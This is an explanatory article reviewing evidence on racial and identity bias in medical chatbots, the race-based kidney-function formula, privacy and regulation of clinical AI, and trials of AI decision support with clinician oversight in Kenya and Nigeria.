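Kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product of muscle, from the blood. When they fail, creatinine builds up, and a formula converts its level into an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), where a lower number means worse kidney function. *Impact of Different Glomerular Filtration Rate Equations on Metformin Eligibility* gives the 2009 formula and its 2021 replacement. For a man whose creatinine (S) is above 0.9 mg/dL, they reduce to:

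- 2009: eGFR = 141 × (S/0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age, then × 1.159 if he is Black
- 2021: eGFR = 142 × (S/0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

If the 2009 formula gives 18 before the multiplier, a Black patient's result becomes 18 × 1.159 = 20.9. US patients can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their eGFR is 20 or below. For Black patients, the multiplier raised every unadjusted result between about 17.3 and 20 above that threshold.

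The 2021 formula drops the multiplier, and its developers also refitted the other numbers. For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.8 mg/dL, the 2009 formula gives 20.2 if he is Black and 17.4 if he isn't. The 2021 formula gives 18.5 either way, so the Black patient qualifies under it.

According to NIDDK's *Demographics & eGFR Accuracy*, removing race from the equation used to estimate kidney function introduced a small error that is acceptable for routine decisions. Measuring cystatin C, another substance in the blood, reduces this error.

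The harm from the old formula was real and large. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets US transplant policy, voted in June 2022 to prohibit calculations that include race, according to OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*. A further policy, in force from 5 January 2023, restored lost waiting time. As UNOS's *Implementation notice* explains, a hospital has to document that a Black candidate's eGFR was over 20 with the race-based calculation and would have been 20 or less without it. (UNOS is the United Network for Organ Sharing, a transplant nonprofit.)

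The correction shortened waits for more than 21,000 people by just over a year and a half on average, according to the American Kidney Fund. The fund also reports about five more transplants among Black patients for every 1,000 listings. HealthDay (2026) describes a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that also linked the correction to higher transplant rates among Black patients.

Doctors and laboratories caused this harm by using a race-based formula, and chatbots were not involved. The harm makes the review's last premise plausible, but it isn't evidence that anyone has acted on such a formula because a chatbot recommended it. The transplant system had already banned the old calculation by the time Omiye's team tested the models in 2023. A chatbot's outdated answer could still mislead a doctor calculating an eGFR by hand or explaining a result to a patient.

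There is some indirect evidence that clinicians would act on such claims. In the 2016 study behind several of the nine questions, trainees' false beliefs about race influenced how they said they would treat patients. In the Kenyan study, which wasn't about race, doctors and clinical officers adopted more than half of GPT-4o's harmful recommendations.

### Changing only the patient's identity

A more direct test for biased treatment is to give a model the same case twice and change only the patient's race. The review cites one such test, in which models suggested weaker pain relief for a Black patient with chest pain than for a white one. In that test, reported in *AI chatbots not yet ready for clinical use*, Au Yeung, Kraljevic and colleagues (2023) tried one scenario on two models, though the review's preprint attributes the result to "multiple LLMs". The models were the December 2022 version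 of ChatGPT and Foresight, a King's College London model that predicts diagnoses and other medical events from patients' records.

Both models offered the Black patient weaker pain relief. Foresight also suggested cocaine as a possible cause of the chest pain, but only for the white patient. Au Yeung and colleagues point out that doctors' prescribing also differs by race, so the models may have learned the pattern from them. This explanation is reasonable, but a single scenario is very little evidence.

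A larger test of pain assessment found no such gap. *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race* (Deb and Rodman, 2024) repeated the 2016 experiment with GPT-4 and Gemini Pro and compared their answers with those of the original 222 trainees. Neither the models' nor the trainees' pain ratings differed significantly by the patient's race. However, Gemini Pro accepted 24% of the false statements about race and biology, compared with 12% for the trainees and 9% for GPT-4.

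Among both humans and models, Black patients were less likely to get a high pain rating when false beliefs were more common. The estimate is very imprecise (odds ratio 0.09, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.64). Deb and Rodman measured pain ratings, not prescriptions, so their result doesn't directly contradict the finding about pain relief. But it makes it hard to defend, on the review's evidence, a general claim that chatbots undertreat Black patients' pain.

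A chatbot's diagnosis can also change with the patient's identity. *Assessing Biases in Medical Decisions via Clinician and AI Chatbot Responses* tested ChatGPT-4 and Bard on 19 cases in May 2023, varying the patient's race, gender and income. In one case, a chatbot suggested coronary artery disease for white women but not for Black or Hispanic women. The researchers kept only the first response to each version, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

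Daneshjou's group had the same problem when they looked beyond race. Chang, Srivathsa and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models*, wrote 38 prompts, 21 of which mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity, and ran each once on each of four models from 2024. Depending on the model, 43–62% of responses were inappropriate when the prompt mentioned such an identity, and 47–65% when it didn't. Those totals alone show no sign of bias. Inaccuracy was the most common fault in both groups.

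The bias appears in the content of the answers. One response to a gay man with a runny nose and a cough included an instruction to "be honest" about his symptoms. That instruction didn't appear when the word "gay" wasn't in the prompt. Another response gave the patient's history of male sexual partners as a reason for a possible diagnosis of COVID-19.

However, a model also recommended a heart test for a healthy student partly because he was interested in a career in cardiology. Models seem to give too much weight to whatever details a note contains, which may explain some of their apparent prejudice. Prejudice and this kind of error would affect a gay patient in much the same way, but they might need different remedies.

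Chang and colleagues also cite a large study of emergency department cases by Omar and colleagues (2025), which found that models recommended mental health interventions for LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times more often than was clinically appropriate. This is much stronger evidence of skewed care than a few odd answers because the study measured the models' recommendations across many cases.

### Invented patients and newer models

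In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the patients invented by OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models that write out reasoning before they answer. Each model produced 100 cases per prompt, with 10 prompts for each of 18 conditions, so the two models produced 36,000 cases in all. The researchers compared the patients' race and gender with published US figures.

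o3-mini over-represented Black patients by a median of 44 percentage points, and DeepSeek-R1 by 31. For example, if 40% of real patients with a condition are Black and 60% of the invented ones are, the gap is 20 points. An earlier study found a median of 15 points for GPT-4, though with somewhat different prompts. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 under-represented women by medians of 27 and 23 points, respectively, and consistently exaggerated the share of whichever gender has the condition more often.

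DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning suggests why a model might overrepresent some groups. In a sample of 20 cases, it chose patients on the grounds that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group, without using any figures. That confuses a higher rate with a larger share of patients. If a disease is twice as common in a group that makes up 14% of the population, that group accounts for about 25% of patients, since 0.28/(0.28 + 0.86) is roughly 0.25. A model that always picks the group with the higher rate will make that group 100% of patients.

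Racial skew in the cases a model invents doesn't by itself show that its medical advice is biased, because a patient's race is already fixed when a doctor asks for advice. A model could make nearly every invented patient with sarcoidosis Black and still recommend the same tests for a Black and a white patient with the same symptoms. Docking and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to test the effect on clinical decisions. The risk is clearer in education, where the review proposes using models to write practice cases. Students who see hundreds of these cases could learn to overlook a disease in patients who don't fit the pattern.

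*Same child, different risk* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of childhood obesity, tested the newest models covered here. The seven models included GPT-5.3 Instant, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Thinking. The researchers described two ten-year-olds who differed in one respect, such as race or family income, and asked which had the higher risk of obesity, all else being equal. Most models chose the Black or Hispanic child over the white child on most topics. When both children had the same added risk factor, the models chose the low-income child in 40 of 42 comparisons.

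Whether this is bias depends on which factors "equal" covers. Black and Hispanic children in the United States have higher rates of obesity, so a model's answer could be reflecting the statistics. But if the two children also have the same diet, family income and neighbourhood, there is much less reason to choose either child.

The models' inconsistency is harder to excuse. When Wang and colleagues repeated each question after giving both children the same risk factor, such as too little sleep, the models' answers changed in 81 of 252 comparisons. But none of the seven models used stigmatising language when the question didn't mention a group.

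### Would better data help?

The review proposes training models on curated medical datasets and gathering more diverse data, partly through outreach to under-represented patients. More diverse data should help when a model's training data includes too little about a group, as with the 2024 models that failed to suggest a recommended preventive antibiotic for a man with male and female partners. It won't remove the race-based kidney multiplier, because that error came from a formula the medical profession had endorsed. Adding more Black patients' records from the years when hospitals used the formula would only give the model more examples of the error.

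Curating the training data can also leave race-based claims in place. Someone selecting reliable medical text in 2015 would have kept the 2009 formula because it was standard. Curators have to know which medical claims are outdated and keep checking as guidelines change. Foresight was trained on real hospital data but still suggested weaker pain relief for the Black patient, and Med-PaLM 2 repeated racial myths despite its medical fine-tuning. These cases are consistent with the mixed evidence on whether medical training improves accuracy.

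In the preprint, Omiye and colleagues also suggest that language models could generate synthetic medical data to make training sets more diverse. The 36,000 invented cases are a good reason for caution, because they greatly overrepresent Black patients among people with certain diseases, and a new model trained on them would learn the same error. Docking and colleagues propose instructing the model to match real disease statistics, or showing it the cases it has already written so that it varies the next one. They haven't tested either method, but a developer could check the result by counting the patients by race before using the data.

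## Privacy, regulation and the advice to keep a human in the loop

Omiye and colleagues suggest training models on hospital records to reduce bias, but a model can later reproduce some of the patient information in those records. They point out in the preprint that the pre-training data of earlier models included phone numbers and email addresses. A model that has often seen a name beside a phone number may produce the number when a prompt contains the name, because that is the most probable continuation. Removing names and numbers before training reduces this risk.

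The review's other privacy concern is that a model may correctly infer a person's race, income or religion from what they type, without having seen any data about them. Cleaning the training text doesn't prevent this, because the model learns the patterns from other people. As evidence, the review cites a 2018 study in which Jennifer Golbeck used people's Twitter accounts to predict whether they would recover from alcoholism. Golbeck didn't use a large language model, and the preprint says only that such models "may have these abilities as well". Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich confirmed this later in 2023, when they had language models guess the location, income and sex of Reddit users from their posts. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time.

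### HIPAA depends on the contract

A more immediate problem for doctors is what happens to the patient details they type in. The US health privacy law, HIPAA, restricts how healthcare providers and their business partners use and share protected health information, which is health data that can be tied to a patient. Violations can bring fines of millions of dollars, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches healthcare product line signs up major US hospitals*. Before an AI company can handle this information for a hospital, the two must sign a business associate agreement, a contract that commits the company to protecting the data.

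The preprint says that no publicly available model was HIPAA compliant, but compliance depends on how a model is used. A hospital could lawfully use GPT-4 under the right contract and safeguards, while one of its doctors broke the law by pasting the same patient's notes into a personal account. The statement was correct as a warning about the free ChatGPT website, but it was misleading about language models in general even in August 2023, since the preprint's introduction mentions a partnership to build GPT-4 into Epic, a major electronic health record system.

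OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* now lists six products available with a business associate agreement, including ChatGPT for Healthcare, ChatGPT for Clinicians and a version of its API with modified data retention. Consumer ChatGPT isn't on the list. OpenAI turns some features off by default in its healthcare workspaces and, according to The Decoder, doesn't train its models on what customers share there. Anthropic and Google also sign such agreements for some of their business products. A hospital therefore has to check the particular product and its settings, because a contract with a company may not cover all its products.

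### A model on the hospital's own server

The review's remedy is to build models into electronic health record systems. That alone doesn't keep data in the hospital, because a button in the record system can still send the patient's notes to an outside company. For example, the tool used in the Kenyan clinics discussed earlier is built into their record system but sends the notes, without names or other identifiers, to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

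Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, the Brussels university hospital described earlier, went further. It runs Qwen3-235B, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on its own server, and no patient data leave the hospital's network. When a doctor opens the assistant from a patient's record, Epic issues a temporary access token that limits the assistant to data the doctor is already allowed to see. The software adds the patient's allergies, medications and up to 20 internal documents to the prompt, and can fetch letters and reports from other Brussels providers.

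This avoids sending records to a vendor, but it required a $400,000 server, which the hospital also uses for research and clinical coding. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel estimate that hardware for a smaller model would cost under $50,000. A hospital that keeps its data in-house may also have to forgo the best model. Regulations prevented Lausanne University Hospital from sending patient data to outside services, so *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* tested only open models with 1 to 24 billion parameters, the largest about a tenth of the size of the Brussels model.

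Local hosting does not prevent a model from inferring private traits from a patient's notes. The Brussels project showed that the review's remedy is feasible and popular with staff, but not that it improves care, because the team chose not to measure patient outcomes or time saved.

### What the law requires

The review says very little about regulation. In one paragraph, it calls for standard ways to validate models across clinical tasks and for governance that protects privacy and addresses transparency, fairness and accuracy, but it names no regulator or law.

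In the United States, much of the software that advises clinicians falls outside the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) authority over medical devices. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software that meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
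- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It is meant to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, and not rely primarily on the software. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) gives the full wording.

Software that meets all four conditions doesn't have to satisfy the FDA's requirements before or after it goes on sale, according to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The FDA revised its interpretation of them on 6 January 2026, in *Clinical Decision Support Software*. Its commissioner presented the change as promoting AI innovation, but the guidance doesn't specifically mention AI, as Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*.

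On validation, the FDA has, if anything, moved away from the review's recommendations. It withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software the next day, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). Guidance isn't binding, so withdrawing it removed no legal duty, but it left developers with one fewer common method to follow.

Regulators have paid more attention to transparency and fairness. In December 2023, the US health department finalised a rule, HTI-1, that required makers of certified health record systems to show users how the predictive tools they supply were developed and tested. Two years later, the department proposed dropping those disclosures. A 2024 rule under the Affordable Care Act required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by decision support tools, which would include calculators that adjust for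 race.

The European Union regulates more of this software as medical devices. Saint-Luc notified the Belgian medicines agency of its assistant under a provision for devices that hospitals build for their own use. The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, adds duties for high-risk systems, including documentation and human oversight. These duties were not due to apply to AI in medical devices before August 2027, but Saint-Luc prepared early by documenting the assistant's known limitations, tracking versions and training users not to rely on it too heavily.

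The review's privacy requirement is the closest to being met, mostly through laws that predate ChatGPT. Existing rules only partly cover transparency and fairness. The clearest gap is standard validation, because neither the FDA nor the EU has set a common test that a language model must pass before doctors use it for advice.

### Five pieces of advice

The preprint's advice to clinicians is spread over several sections. It comes down to this:

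- Always keep a human in the loop, so that a person checks the output before anyone acts on it.
- Use models to assist clinicians, not to replace them.
- Learn to write good prompts.
- Don't enter information that identifies a patient.
- Audit and evaluate models regularly.

The advice about identifiers is right for a public chatbot but too strict for a product covered by a HIPAA agreement, which may need the patient's whole chart to summarise it. Writing good prompts has become less important where the software supplies them. Kenyan clinical officers never write a prompt, because the clinics' quality team wrote one that runs in the background. Writing them still helps in Brussels, where radiotherapy staff worked out good prompts and shared them.

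The first piece of advice is the most important, and it assumes that the clinician will catch the model's errors. The FDA's fourth condition rests on a similar assumption, since it exempts software on the grounds that a professional can check the reasons for its advice. The review warns that confident language could lead users to "blindly trust" a model, which is a reason to doubt both assumptions.

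### The Kenyan trial

The strongest test of this assumption took place at Penda Health, the chain of Kenyan clinics in the earlier record review. Penda has since rebuilt its tool as AI Consult, which checks the notes automatically during each visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with red for critical concerns.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (June 2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. They enrolled 9,691 patients and phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Physicians who didn't know which officers had the tool judged each case.

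Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). But when the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, so the trial didn't establish a difference.

The raw and adjusted figures probably point in opposite directions because patients were split unevenly between the two groups at many clinics. An invented example shows how this can happen:

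| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 4 of 400 (1.0%) | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 34 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 31 of 1,400 (2.2%) |

AI does better in each clinic but worse overall because most of the AI patients attended the clinic where failure is more common. The real imbalances were about this large. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. The adjusted analysis largely compares officers within the same clinic, and the estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics. Differences between individual officers may also have contributed.

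The adjusted result is the better guide, but it is imprecise. It amounts to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. A trial large enough to detect modest effects on hospitalisation or death might need over 100,000 patients, according to the University of Birmingham.

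The trial also tested oversight more directly. A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and rated 91.8% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered only 28.4% of these decisions justified.

Only 82 of the 1,000 pieces of advice fell short of "safe and appropriate", so at least 634 of the 716 unjustified decisions concerned advice that the panel had approved. The officers' main failing was that they didn't act fully on good advice, rather than that they accepted bad advice. Some may have had reasons that weren't recorded, such as a patient who couldn't afford a test. Red alerts appear when the model flags a serious problem, so these figures don't describe ordinary decisions.

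### Fewer errors on paper

An earlier study of the same tool had more favourable results. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits between January and April 2025, although its two groups add up to 39,579. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 of these visits. In the main part of the study, clinicians with AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI funded the study and chose the raters, and several of its authors came from the company. The share of patients who reported not feeling better did not differ significantly between the groups (3.8% with AI and 4.3% without).

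The gains depended on how Penda managed its staff. During the first month, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, and the rate was only slightly lower for clinicians with the tool than for those who couldn't see the alerts. Some clinicians with the tool were writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine, so the warning came too late. Penda sped up the software, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other.

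Physicians found treatment errors in 33.6% of visits where the tool's final verdict on treatment was green, so a clinician who takes green to mean the treatment is right will miss these errors.

### Advice and independent doctors in Nigeria

Korom and colleagues' raters saw only records, and a tool that improves the notes can make care look better than it was. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, avoided this problem at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers with a three-year diploma examined 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each, received advice from a language model and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient independently, and later compared the worker's two plans. The physicians didn't know which plan was which, except during the early weeks, when a software error put the unassisted plan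 first. The researchers excluded those patients from the ratings. No patient received treatment based on the model's advice.

The workers said the advice helped them provide better care in 95% of cases, and they changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. But the physicians found errors in 64% of the plans before the advice and 63% after it.

Academic doctors who read the records of 59 selected patients judged that the advice cut the share of plans with errors by 16 percentage points. Physicians who had met the same patients put the reduction at about 4 points, which wasn't statistically significant. The academics had more training and may have been right, particularly about high blood pressure, which explained much of the gap. Still, the disagreement is a reason to be careful with Korom and colleagues' error rates, which come from the same kind of record review.

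Abaluck and colleagues also measured how well the workers filtered the advice, using GPT-5 to compare each recommendation with the physician's plan. Of the recommended changes, 53% would have brought the worker's plan closer to the physician's, compared with 58% of the changes the workers followed. The workers followed 37% of the recommendations that moved towards the physician's plan and 34% of those that moved away from it, which is barely better than choosing at random. However, the physicians' plans weren't perfect either.

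People can also turn good advice into a mistake. In one case, a worker received the model's advice to confirm that a malaria test was positive before starting treatment, but deleted the test from the plan and kept the drug. The patient had malaria, so the drug would have been right by chance.

### What is left of the case for oversight

None of these studies removed the clinician, so they don't show that a model would do better alone. The model also depends on what the clinician notices and writes down. When Abaluck and colleagues gave it the physician's description of the patient instead of the health worker's, its advice on laboratory tests improved, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that moved away from the physician's plan. Clinicians also stop some harm. In the earlier Kenyan record review, they didn't adopt 48 of the 115 harmful recommendations.

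That is a good reason to keep a person in the loop, but it does little to justify trusting a model that would be unsafe without one. A hospital that relies on human checking should measure how often its staff catch the model's errors and how often they reject its good advice. The FDA's condition requires much less, since it ensures only that a reviewer is available in principle.

The review's advice to audit regularly therefore matters more than its brief mention suggests, and user complaints are a poor substitute for audits. In the Brussels pilot, physicians rated only 5.8% of the assistant's answers. The Nigerian workers reported an error in 0.5% of cases, perhaps because each report meant extra paperwork, but 56% agreed in a final survey that the advice had contained errors. An audit needs independent reviewers to examine a sample of ordinary visits, including those where nobody complained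 and the signal was green.
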